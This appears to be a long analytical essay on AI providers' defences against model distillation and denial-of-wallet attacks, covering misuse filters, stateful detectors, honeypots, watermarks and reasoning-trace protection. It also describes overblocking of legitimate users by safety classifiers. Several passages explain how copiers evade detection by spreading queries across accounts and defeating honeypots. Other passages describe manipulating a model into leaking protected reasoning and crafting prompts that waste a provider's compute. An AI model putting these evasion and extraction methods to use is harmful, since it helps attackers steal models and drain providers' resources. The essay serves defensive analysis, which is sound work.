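In general, the share of flags that are right is

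*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

where *π* is the share of requests that are hostile, *d* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the false positive rate. When *π* is tiny, catching more attacks barely helps. A perfect detection rate would raise the share of correct flags from 8.7% to 9.1%. To make half the flags right, the provider would have to cut false positives to about a tenth, or one legitimate request in 10,500.

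When harmful requests are rare, a filter that catches more of them can still be right less often when it flags something. At the strictest setting on a standard set of security questions, Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones. Kimi K3 caught only 57.6% but wrongly flagged 0.13%, which was a single question out of 750. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, about 0.3% of the probe's flags would be right, compared with about 4% of Kimi K3's. Both would do better on general traffic, because the harmless questions came from a test designed to provoke wrongful refusals. The comparison still shows why a sensitive probe works well as a first filter but badly on its own.

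### Pooling evidence from one account

A provider can greatly improve these odds by waiting for several flags from the same account. Suppose each account sends 20 requests, and one account in 10,000 sends only hostile ones. With the same filter, a provider that acts after three flags would catch practically all the hostile accounts, while an honest account would have only about one chance in 900,000 of collecting three flags by accident. Among a million accounts, the provider would act against 100 hostile ones and, on average, one honest one, so about 99% of the accounts it acted against would be hostile.

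Copying rarely triggers such flags, so the provider has to look at the whole series of requests. Detection that uses a customer's earlier queries is called stateful, and *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposed the first general stateful method for detecting model extraction.

PRADA was designed for models that sort inputs such as images into classes. For each new query, it measures the distance to the closest earlier query from the same customer in the same class. Juuti and colleagues found that an ordinary customer's distances roughly followed a bell curve. Attackers often generated queries by altering earlier ones in fixed steps, so their distances bunched around a few values. Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA calculates a score between 0 and 1 for how closely they fit a bell curve, and raises an alarm if the score is too low.

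In tests on two image-recognition models, PRADA usually caught attackers soon after they began sending artificial queries. It detected three of the four attack methods after 120 to 550 queries at suitable settings, and the fourth after more than 5,000. But a setting strict enough to catch every attack on a traffic-sign model also produced many false alarms when a customer sent successive pictures of the same sign, as a self-driving car would.

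An attacker who knew how PRADA works could hide by adding three to ten dummy queries for each useful one. At 2.8 cents a query, this would raise the price of 10,000 useful queries from $280 to between $1,120 and $3,080. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could also avoid detection by using enough accounts. PRADA doesn't test an account until it has sent about 100 queries, so 100 accounts would be enough for 10,000 queries, and they would cost $26 at 26 cents each.

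PRADA also failed against later attacks. *ES Attack* (2020) reports that PRADA detected none of 300,000 artificial images and responded too slowly for commercial use. On text, it did no better than guessing. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) found that it flagged 51.6% of ordinary users' query streams and 49.0% of attackers'. SEAT, a later method that looks for similar pairs of queries, flagged 14.3% of ordinary users and 15.0% of attackers.

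Liu and colleagues instead compare a whole batch of requests, called a window, with a sample of past ordinary traffic. A small language model turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar requests get similar lists. The detector then calculates

average similarity within the window + average similarity within the sample − 2 × average similarity between the two

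If both come from the same kind of traffic, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the window contains many requests about one narrow subject, those requests resemble each other more than they resemble ordinary traffic, and the result rises. The provider sets the alarm level by comparing batches of ordinary traffic with each other, so it needs no examples of attacks.

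With windows of 1,500 requests, this method wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary windows. Its success depended on how much of the window came from the attacker:

| Attacker's share of the window | Windows detected |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

Small windows were nearly useless against diluted attacks. In a test on five of the fourteen datasets, cutting the window from 1,500 requests to 100 reduced the detection rate from 93.6% to 4.8% when the attack made up 10% of requests.

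If only one request in 10,000 is hostile, 1,500 requests picked at random will usually contain none. A provider therefore has to group requests by account, payment card or network before it can use the test. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.3% per window, a service with 100 million requests a day would test about 67,000 windows of 1,500 requests and have about 200 false alarms to investigate each day.

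The method also depends on a clean sample of ordinary traffic. When attackers' requests made up 1% of that sample, the detection rate for attacks at a 5% share of traffic fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When attackers' requests made up 5% of the sample, the detector wrongly flagged 62.7% of ordinary windows. If a provider has hosted copiers for months without noticing, its sample may already contain their requests.

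Attackers can choose queries that look more ordinary, but this can make the copy worse. In one test, this approach reduced detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70% and the copy's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%.

### Linking the accounts

Spreading queries over many accounts works because it leaves the provider with too little evidence about each one. Suppose every request from a copier has some feature, such as a rigid format, that half of ordinary requests also have. Each request with that feature doubles the odds that the account belongs to a copier. If one account in 10,000 belongs to a copier, an account must send 14 such requests in a row before it is more likely than not to be a copier's. The campaign that OpenAI described in July 2026 averaged four requests per user, and after four such requests the probability is only 0.16%. But if the provider can tell that 100 accounts with four requests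 each belong together, it can combine the evidence from all 400 requests.

Anthropic linked the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek through identical patterns and coordinated timing as well as shared payment methods. It interpreted the timing as load balancing, in which software divides a queue of work among accounts to get through it faster. As well as new accounts at their limit and heavy use of cheap subscriptions, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for volumes that only a large company would normally need. All of these signs also have innocent explanations:

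| Signal | Why a copier shows it | Who else might |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of prompts with the same structure | A training set needs many answers of one kind | An insurer sorting claims, or a researcher running a benchmark |
| Synchronised traffic from several accounts | One program divides the work among them | A company running jobs overnight |
| Shared payment method | One buyer pays for all the accounts | An employer or a family |
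| New account at its limit | The account may not last long | A start-up on launch day |
| Heavy use of a cheap subscription | Extra queries cost nothing | A developer with agents running all night |

Several signals together are much stronger evidence than any one alone, but only if they have separate causes. For example, a start-up that buys five subscriptions on one card and uses them for the same overnight job will show all five signals.

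Attackers can also make their requests harder to link. The three agencies say that some companies reselling access to several models automatically hide information about the user, and that copiers switch to another route when a provider blocks one. Copiers also spread work across providers, so each provider sees only part of it. A reseller proxy that mixes copying with other customers' requests lowers the attacker's share of each window, and Liu and colleagues' test is weakest when that share is low.

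### Honest customers who look like attackers

The calculation in which 99% of account decisions were correct depends on false flags falling on honest accounts at random. In practice, they cluster on people whose work resembles an attack. Suppose that one honest account in 1,000 belongs to a toxicologist or security tester, and that the filter flags every request from these specialists and none from other honest users. The average false positive rate is still 0.1%, but waiting for three flags before acting no longer helps. Among a million accounts, the provider would act against 100 attackers and 1,000 specialists, so it would again be right only 9% of the time.

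Legitimate security work can be hard to distinguish from abuse. Anthropic lists penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to break into its systems, among the "high-risk dual use" activities that Claude Fable 5 blocks. It acknowledges that these activities are part of security professionals' daily work, but the text of a request doesn't show whether the client has given permission. Safety researchers who test for jailbreaks have the same problem, since their job is to send requests that the model should refuse.

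Evaluators run into filters even when they aren't testing safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports Fable 5's results on a set of graduate-level science questions given by the testing company Vals AI. The model scored 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's safeguards blocked, and 55.56% when blocked questions counted as failures. Fable's overall score across the company's tests barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. An average can therefore hide how much a filter limits the model's usefulness to one group.

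Some of these false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block anyway, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. At launch, it said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries refused by the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, because a session can contain many queries and Fable's filters cover more subjects.

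On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government put export controls on the model, having learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards to find software flaws. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic says less capable models, including its own older ones, could find the same flaws. Before the relaunch, it trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. A provider that has lost almost three weeks of sales over what it considered a borderline case will probably accept many false alarms to avoid another suspension.

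Biology is one of the few areas where the share of unnecessary flags can be estimated. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In August it retrained the classifier with more detailed rules, and in its tests the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. If the new classifier still catches what it should, as Anthropic says it generally does, roughly 85% of the original flags were on requests that the company now considers acceptable. Anthropic still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so many professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for their research without special access.

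The next version, Fable 5.1, had the same trade-off. Anthropic says it produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch but is still more likely than Opus 5 to block a request.

### Review, appeals and lost customers

Human reviewers can correct some of a filter's mistakes, but paying them is expensive. In the running example of 100 million requests a day, a filter with the rates above would flag about 109,500 of them. If reviewers earning $30 an hour spent two minutes on each flag, the provider would pay $109,500 a day. The wrongful blocks cost $10,000 at 10 cents each, and review would cost about eleven times as much, so letting the filter block some innocent requests is cheaper.

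Review makes more sense before closing an account, when a mistake might cost the customer $100. If each account sends 20 requests, the same traffic comes from 5 million accounts, of which 500 are hostile. If false flags are random, the provider would have to review about 506 accounts a day, at a total cost of $10,120 if each review costs an assumed $20. If they fall mainly on specialists, it would have to review about 5,500, at a cost of $110,000. Most of those 5,500 would belong to honest people. The provider could verify them once and then leave them alone, which is a strong economic argument for its verification programmes.

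Appeals are the best public evidence of mistaken bans. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives figures for the first half of 2026, and Anthropic published the same counts for the previous half-year:

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
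| Overturned, as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold, while overturned bans rose almost 25-fold. The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled, which suggests that Anthropic made more mistakes per ban, became more willing to correct them, or both.

The true error rate is hard to estimate from these figures. If everyone wrongly banned appealed and won, 0.37% of bans in the first half of 2026 were mistaken. If unappealed bans were mistaken as often as appealed ones, the rate would be 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. The true rate is probably well below 10.6%, because a reseller with thousands of disposable accounts has little reason to appeal. The bans also cover every kind of violation, not only mass probing.

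Assuming each appeal took 15 minutes and cost $7.50 to handle, the 398,000 appeals would have cost Anthropic about $3 million. Losing customers could easily cost more. If one in every 2,400 wrongful blocks made a $20-a-month subscriber cancel for a year, Anthropic would lose $240 in revenue alone, or an average of 10 cents per wrongful block.

### Privacy

Stateful detection works only if the provider keeps a record of what customers have asked. Anthropic could already do this for consumer accounts, but it had agreed with many companies to keep none of their data. Anthropic announced a new retention policy for its most capable models, effective 9 June 2026, that affected organisations with these agreements.

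Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement before the end of the summer. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that companies objected because it made the models difficult to use with sensitive information. In September Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which is intended to eventually monitor for misuse while preserving the privacy of keeping no data. OpenAI had announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August.

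Under Anthropic's arrangement, the customer stores the logs in its own cloud and holds the encryption keys, while Anthropic runs the detection software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic's employees no longer review the flags. Many of these customers have staff cleared to read privileged legal documents or drug safety reports that an outside reviewer might not be allowed to see.

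This moves the cost of human review to the customer. It may also make suspicious requests harder to compare across customers, depending on what information the software sends back to Anthropic. A bank has good reason to investigate when an employee misuses its account. But a company that opened its account to copy the model would be reviewing its own flagged requests, so the arrangement is safe only for customers Anthropic has already vetted.

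## Can a provider make its answers less useful for copying?

A copier who passes for an ordinary customer will get answers, however good the provider's filters are. The provider can still make each answer worth less as training material. If only a share *v* of the answers improves the copy, each useful answer costs the copier

(*c* + *a*/*b*) / *v*

where *c* is again the price of a query, *a* the price of an account and *b* the number of queries it lasts. Halving *v* raises the copier's cost as much as doubling the price of both queries and accounts. But honest customers use the same endpoint, and most ways of lowering *v* take something from them too.

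### Showing less

The mildest option is to withhold information that accompanies the answer, such as token scores. Few deployed models still show these scores, according to Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*

Hiding the reasoning trace costs both sides more. Anthropic bills hidden reasoning as output, so customers who see only a summary still pay for the full trace. In the earlier example of a 22.8-cent query with 5,000 reasoning tokens, 20 cents goes to text the customer can't read.

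O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues against hiding reasoning traces from a developer's perspective. He says the trace, though not always reliable, is often the first sign that an automated agent is going wrong. Someone who can read it may be able to stop the agent before it does something destructive.

How much a copier loses when a provider summarizes or removes its model's reasoning depends on the skill. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese financial news report, Anthropic trained one model on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of faults in real software projects, and the second scored 71.8%. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) found that removing the reasoning cut a student model's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4% but did not affect its ability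 to generate code.

The two programming results differ, perhaps because repairing a large project takes more reasoning than writing a short program. In both, the student kept most of its programming skill, the ability MiniMax and Moonshot allegedly wanted. Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can narrow the remaining gap. Hiding the reasoning therefore looks like a much better defence for mathematics than for code.

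### Tying the reasoning to one conversation

A model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. Anthropic therefore sends the reasoning to the developer in an encrypted "thinking block", which the developer's program sends back with the next message. OpenAI says that the people behind the July 2026 campaign got around its encryption, without breaking it, by manipulating the model into reproducing the protected text.

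Both companies now tie the reasoning to the conversation that produced it. According to Anthropic's developer help page *Preserved thinking*, the API checks whether the instructions, tools or earlier messages have changed. If they have, it returns an error unless the developer has chosen to continue without the affected reasoning.

Legitimate programs also change earlier messages. They shorten long conversations to save money, insert reminders or switch tools halfway through a task. Anthropic offers new functions for some of these jobs, but developers have to rewrite their software to use them. Developers who let the API drop the reasoning instead may pay for many more output tokens. If the model has to repeat 5,000 tokens of reasoning at $40 per million tokens, each interruption costs 20 cents, and 50 interruptions a day add $10 to the cost of running an agent.

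The technical version of Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* lists further complications. A developer who removes a password or personal data from a conversation must also remove all the reasoning that followed its first appearance. When a safeguard diverts a question to another model, that model can't read the first one's reasoning. A chemist whose harmless question triggers a filter therefore gets an answer from a weaker model that also lacks the earlier reasoning.

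OpenAI's version has similar drawbacks. In GPT-6.2, changing an earlier message makes the API discard the reasoning that follows, and 日本時事新聞 reports that this can mean higher bills, longer waits and sometimes worse answers. But honest users also get some benefits. Leaving a conversation unchanged lets Anthropic's API reuse stored input more often, which lowers the price. Anthropic's restrictions on moving reasoning between accounts also help keep a leaked transcript from exposing private information.

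Anthropic first applied the check to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, where it saw the most abuse. This gave established customers time to adapt but made older accounts more valuable to copiers. With Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to every API account.

### Anthropic's October result

In October 2026, Anthropic said that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, a fall of 90 to 99%, according to *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. 日本時事新聞 adds that the figure covers Anthropic's own platform, while the proxy networks that Anthropic described in February also used other companies' clouds.

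This narrows the result, because a copier who wants finished programs, practice tasks or grades may be able to collect almost as many as before. The earlier estimate that 16 million exchanges might cost 10 to 100 times as much therefore applies only to a copier who needs the traces. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so its count would fall if some copiers switched to a method it can't detect, just as it would if they stopped.

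Besides the check on conversations, Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and says the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. According to 许, accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of their first attempt.

Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests since 24 September, provided that the safeguard that blocked them has a false positive rate below 0.1%. Suppose a copier's attempts cost 3.3 cents each and 1% succeed. Each success then costs 3.3 cents if blocked requests are free, and $3.30 if Anthropic charges for them in full. An honest customer who has one request in 1,000 wrongly blocked pays about $1 for blocked requests on a $1,000 bill. Few defences raise a copier's costs so much more than other customers', although customers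 who study how models reason will probably have more than one request in 1,000 blocked.

Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. At the $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens that it charged for Claude Sonnet in February, each trillion would have brought in $3 million as input or $15 million as output, before computing costs. 许 reports that Anthropic acknowledges the awkward incentive to keep serving distillers, who are paying customers and expensive to stop. A provider with idle computers and no lead to protect may reasonably prefer to sell to them.

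### OpenAI's November result

OpenAI published a description of its defences on 20 November 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI trains the model to refuse requests for its protected reasoning while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. One classifier checks the customer's input, and another checks everything the model sends out, including data for outside tools. OpenAI also bans networks of linked accounts every week.

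OpenAI had six attacker models try to extract the target model's reasoning, to test how well it was protected. The attackers could see only what an outside customer sees, and they adapted to the target's replies. The last column of this table converts the average success rates into the number of attacks needed, assuming attacks succeed independently.

| Reasoning sought | GPT-6 Astra with its original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra with updated defences | Average attacks per success |
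|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% | From 1.9 to 500 |
| From the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% | From 4.4 to 111 |

A copier who can use either kind of trace will choose the easier target. The best available success rate therefore fell from 54.0% to 0.9%, which makes each trace about 60 times as expensive. Using the first row alone would give a figure of 270 times.

If each attack takes one 2.8-cent query and each $5 account lasts for 20 queries, the price of a trace still rises from about 51 cents to $31. Extracting 800,000 traces, as many examples as DeepSeek used to distil R1, would then cost about $25 million instead of about $410,000.

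A real copier might pay much less, because one method may work far more often than the average across six attackers. Whoever finds such a method can reuse it until OpenAI notices. OpenAI advises other developers to record successful attacks and retry them whenever they update their defences, which should at least stop old methods from working again.

The comparison also changes both the model and its defences, so it can't show how much each contributed. OpenAI has begun applying some of the new measures to GPT-6 Astra, and repeating the test on that model would help to separate the two effects. 日本時事新聞 also notes that OpenAI gave no rate for legitimate requests blocked by mistake. That rate matters because a system could do very well on the extraction test by refusing every question about its reasoning, which would make it very frustrating to use.

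### Altering the answer

A more aggressive defence changes the answers so that a student model trained on them learns less. A language model writes each token by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then picking one. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues published in 2025, raises the probability of tokens that should make a student perform worse. It estimates their effect using a small model that stands in for the student. A strength setting controls how much the method can distort the answer.

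In the original tests, this defence reduced the student's accuracy by about 40%, but it also reduced the accuracy of the model that customers use by 20%. That is a large loss even when the defence works, and Libon and colleagues found that it often doesn't.

Some researchers argue that to judge a defence that makes answers less useful for copying, you have to state three things about the attacker. The query budget is the total number of queries, and the data budget is the number of different questions the attacker has. The interface profile describes what the API accepts, what it returns and how the provider processes answers in between. Most earlier tests assumed that a copier asks each question once and trains on the answer. But a copier can also ask the same question again, which may cost only a few cents, while good new questions are expensive to produce.

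Libon and colleagues repeated the original experiment with its 5,231 school mathematics problems and small open models. Simple cleaning of the collected text, which takes no extra queries, recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. Doubling the queries restored almost all of it at the three weakest of the five settings. At the sample price, the extra queries would cost a copier $146.

The result also depended on whether the API lets customers write the beginning of the model's answer. When it did, the student gained about five more percentage points, and with larger query budgets the student recovered almost fully at all five settings. DeepSeek offers this feature, while Anthropic removed it from Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and later models. A defence that works in tests on one API could therefore fail on another.

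Libon and colleagues propose a minimum standard that they call the matched-utility budget. Altered answers are wrong more often, so honest customers also have to ask again. The test should allow the copier at least as many queries:

query budget = data budget × average queries an honest customer needs for a correct answer

If altered answers are right 70% of the time and mistakes are independent, an honest customer needs an average of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, queries to get a right answer. The copier should then also get 43% more queries than questions. Libon and colleagues estimate that this budget restored nearly all the student model's accuracy at the defence's stronger settings. The defence had therefore burdened the copier little more than it burdened honest customers.

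This evidence covers one defence on mathematics problems, where the copier can easily recognise a wrong answer. Altering answers might work better for open-ended tasks, such as judging the design of a large program, because a copier would struggle to tell which judgements to throw away, though an honest customer would struggle too.

Libon and colleagues recommend setting the budgets by what the attacker could afford relative to its next best option, such as training a comparable model from scratch. They also want developers to test several kinds of attacker and to repeat the tests whenever the API changes. A defence against a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training should survive millions of queries, but academic tests rarely use close to that many.

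### Planting false trails

The honeypot in *Let Them Steal* is meant to waste the copier's queries while leaving genuine answers intact. For each subject, the provider builds a collection of 1,500 true but nearly useless entries, such as obsolete theories of disease, each linked to three others. A detector gives every session a suspicion score based on the length, wording and number of its questions. Once the score passes a threshold, the provider adds a sentence mentioning a decoy topic to each reply. If the copier's software asks about new topics as they appear in the answers, it will then query one linked decoy after another.

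The tests used GPT-4.1 as the original and a small Llama model as the copy. On medical exam questions, the copy gave the same answer as the original 62.3% of the time after 500 queries without the honeypot, but only 54.1% with it. Across five sets of questions in medicine, finance and law, average agreement fell from 44.0% to 37.8%. Doubling the medical queries to 1,000 raised agreement with the honeypot to 57.2%, still below the 62.3% reached with 500 queries without it. At the sample price, though, the extra 500 queries cost only $14.

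For large attacks, the cost of building decoys has to grow with the number of wasted queries. The paper's argument that this cost can stay fixed holds only until the decoys run out. A collection of 1,500 entries can waste about 1,500 queries, worth $42, and the honeypot's advantage shrank from 11.3 percentage points at 1,000 queries to 8.1 at 2,000. Wasting a tenth of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic alleged would take 1.6 million entries if the copiers pooled their answers and never asked about the same topic twice.

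The argument is weaker still if the copier checks answers effectively. Fact-checking doesn't catch the decoys, because they are true. Simulated attackers who discarded answers that seemed irrelevant threw out so much genuine material that the strictest filter raised their loss from 8.2 points to 15.8. Asking a language model in advance whether a topic would be useful reduced the loss only to 6.2.

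The honeypot's design includes a better test, which is to train a small model on a candidate topic and keep the topic as a decoy only if the model's score improves by no more than two points. A copier could run the same test. If it checked its progress every 100 queries and abandoned any topic that didn't help, each decoy would waste about $2.80 in queries, however large the copier's total budget. The copier would also have to pay for the repeated training, so the total cost the honeypot imposed would depend on the number of decoys and the frequency of checks.

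Attackers can also avoid the honeypot without checking anything, by splitting their queries among many sessions. When they split 500 queries evenly among 20 sessions, the honeypot reduced agreement by only 1.1 points, with a margin of error of 1.4, so it may have had no effect. The accounts in OpenAI's July campaign averaged four requests each, compared with 25 per session in that test. The honeypot also does little against a copier who works through a fixed list of questions, because the answers don't determine what the copier asks next. Anthropic described one prompt arriving in tens of thousands of variations, which sounds more like a fixed list than a program that uses each answer to find new topics.

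In the published results, the detector flagged none of 8,242 legitimate questions. Zero errors in a sample of that size is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.036%. In the running example of 100 million requests a day, that would be as many as 36,000 legitimate requests flagged by mistake. The questions also came from the same exams as the test, so they may not represent ordinary traffic.

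The threshold also has little room for error. At 0.6, the detector reacted after five queries and flagged no honest ones. At 0.5, it flagged 1.3% of honest queries. At 0.7, it took 115 queries to react, and the copy did as well as it would have without the honeypot. In a separate test of heavy legitimate users, the 95th-percentile score was 0.57.

### Marking answers to prove copying later

A provider can also let the copying happen and collect evidence of it with a statistical watermark, a pattern in word choice that readers don't notice but a program can detect. In one common design, a secret rule divides the possible next tokens into two halves, and the model slightly favours one half. Ordinary text of 1,000 tokens should contain about 500 from the favoured half, with a standard deviation of 16. A text with 600 is more than six standard deviations above that, which practically never happens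 by chance.

A student model trained on enough marked text may learn the same preference, and the provider can check the student's answers for it. Finding it could provide the kind of evidence that outsiders found missing from the accusations against Moonshot. It wouldn't always prove that a developer had queried the provider, because the developer could have trained on marked answers that customers posted online.

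Watermarks do almost nothing to prevent copying. In *Let Them Steal*'s comparison, a watermark reduced average agreement only from 44.0% to 43.1%, and it had the largest impact on legitimate users of any defence tested, at 4.8%. That watermark was one older design, so a gentler one might affect users less, though detecting it would take more text. In both cases, watermarking benefits the provider only if the provider can use the evidence against the copier.

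### Changing answers without telling the customer

In February 2026 Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make answers less useful to copiers "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". A developer's analysis of leaked Claude Code source code, cited by Libon and colleagues, described two such measures. One summarised the model's reasoning between tool calls. The other silently added descriptions of fake tools to the model's instructions, presumably so that copiers would collect false examples.

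Secretly giving copiers worse answers has an advantage over banning them, since they keep paying for bad data until they notice, whereas a ban tells them to open another account, perhaps for the price of a 26-cent phone check. But copiers have good reason to look for problems, and they can run the code, verify the arithmetic and compare replies from several accounts. An honest customer who asked the model because they couldn't work out the answer themselves is much less likely to notice that it was made worse.

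In the earlier example, where about 9% of flags were correct, a provider that altered every flagged answer would also mislead more than ten legitimate customers for each hostile one. Suppose one of them is an insurer that uses the model to sort 10,000 claims a day. If the alteration lowered accuracy from 95% to 90%, the insurer would missort 500 more claims a day and might blame its own software.

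Decoy text can mislead readers even when it is true. In one of the honeypot's stock sentences, a historical theory "offers a complementary perspective on the underlying principles" of the subject. This may lead a copier's program to waste a query, but a medical student might also believe it.

A provider can reduce these risks by using only measures it is willing to disclose. When Anthropic's API drops reasoning because a conversation has changed, the response lists the dropped blocks, and the developer can fix the program. A provider that wants to alter answers could say so in its terms and do it only to accounts it has enough evidence to ban. It would still need to check its decisions independently, because customers can't appeal changes they don't know about. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026 after customers appealed. If it had secretly altered those customers' answers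 instead, it would probably have received very few complaints and might have taken that as proof that its detector worked.

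## Can probing be used to run up the provider's bill?

In a denial-of-wallet attack, the attacker only wants to make someone else pay for computation and never reads the answers, so making them less useful does nothing to prevent it.

### Who pays for a query

On a free tier, the provider pays for the answers. At list prices, a 20,000-token answer costs 1 cent on GPT-6 Luna and 80 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra. The provider's loss is probably smaller, because list prices normally include a profit margin. *Free Tier Abuse Economics* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, reports that the model host Chutes closed its free tier in February 2026 and that Z.ai raised prices by over 30%. It attributes both changes to the cost of unlimited free use.

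The provider also bears the cost of probing done through a flat subscription, where ordinary customers can already use far more than they pay for. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, estimated that he used about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each of Anthropic and OpenAI while paying each company $100. A provider can afford such customers if enough others use less than they pay for.

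If the queries go through a business's public chatbot, the business pays. In March 2026, developers found that Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's support chatbot, would write computer code, according to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* Chipotle denied that Pepper could do this, according to CIO.com's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026). CX Foundation (2026) describes people using Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus in a similar way.

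These people wanted the answers and weren't trying to waste anyone's money, but a business on a metered API pays for the requests whatever the motive. On a leading model, a customer's question costs 2.8 cents. A programming task with 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens costs $1.20, about as much as 43 of those questions.

### How much computation one prompt can trigger

Reasoning models decide for themselves how long to work on a problem, so a short question can be very expensive. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, trained a model to write short puzzles that make other models reason for as long as possible. They tested the puzzles on ten models, three of them commercial. The table gives average output, including reasoning, for one version of the attack:

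| Model | Simple factual question | Competition mathematics | Attack prompt | Attack output at $40 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 401 tokens | 9,591 | 24,701 | $0.99 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 | $0.27 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 | $0.87 |
| Average of all ten | 1,158 | 11,926 | 18,759 | $0.75 |

The attack prompts used 16 times as many tokens as simple questions but only about 1.6 times as many as genuine competition problems, which makes them hard to detect. In a test on one open model, two filters together flagged 1.6% of the attack prompts and 1.1% of the competition problems.

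Liu and colleagues also simulated a server that handled one request at a time. If a share *q* of requests is hostile and each takes *r* times as much computation as an honest one, the hostile share of all computation is

*qr* / (*qr* + 1 − *q*)

With answers capped at about 32,000 tokens, the 10% of traffic that was hostile used 64% of the computation, which implies that *r* was about 16. The number of honest requests served per minute fell by half. A cap of about 4,000 tokens reduced the hostile share of computation to 27%.

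The honest traffic in this simulation was all simple factual questions. If it had been competition mathematics, *r* would have been about 1.6 and 10% hostile traffic would have used only about 15% of the computation. This kind of attack therefore does the most damage to a service whose customers mostly ask easy questions.

### Do other customers notice?

A rate limit that counts requests gives little protection against long answers. At 10 requests a minute and 32,768 output tokens per request, an account uses about $13 of output a minute if output is priced at $40 per million tokens.

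In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for prompts that would make eight models write more than 4,000 tokens. Finding one cost about 2 cents for DeepSeek R1, 10 cents for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 cents for an OpenAI model. The prompts rarely worked on unrelated models, but at these prices an attacker can easily afford a new search for each model.

At no more than 10 requests a minute, the attack cut the output of a test server with 16 AI processors to as little as 1% of normal. A smaller server, with four consumer graphics cards, ran out of memory after about 80 prompts. Li and colleagues didn't stress-test commercial services, so these results are a poor guide to what would happen in a large data centre.

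Long answers may barely affect a provider's other customers. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, tested vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models. It uses continuous batching, which lets new requests join and finished ones leave at every step, so a short question doesn't have to wait for a long answer to finish. Even when 50% to 75% of requests were hostile, other users waited only about 3% to 6% longer for their first token.

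Wang and colleagues argue that the weak point is the serving system, not the model. When memory runs short, the system's scheduler has to decide which requests run and which wait. They designed an attack on the scheduler and compared it with three earlier attacks that only lengthen answers. These are the results for one small model, Qwen3-8B, at assumed prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens:

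| Attack | Cost of one run | Other users' average wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.15 seconds |
| Engorgio | $1.18 | 0.12 |
| ExtendAttack | $0.92 | 0.85 |
| LoopLLM | $0.80 | 1.80 |
| Scheduler attack, plain prompts | $0.75 | 11.05 |
| Scheduler attack combined with ExtendAttack | $0.42 | 35.95 |

The cheapest attack increased waiting times the most, while the most expensive had no effect on them. This wasn't true of every model. On a small DeepSeek model, the scheduler attack with plain prompts cost $0.95 and caused a 5-second wait, while ExtendAttack alone cost $0.85 and caused a 13-second wait. The tests also used vLLM's default settings, which didn't limit how much memory one customer could occupy. Spreading the model over eight processors neutralised the attack.

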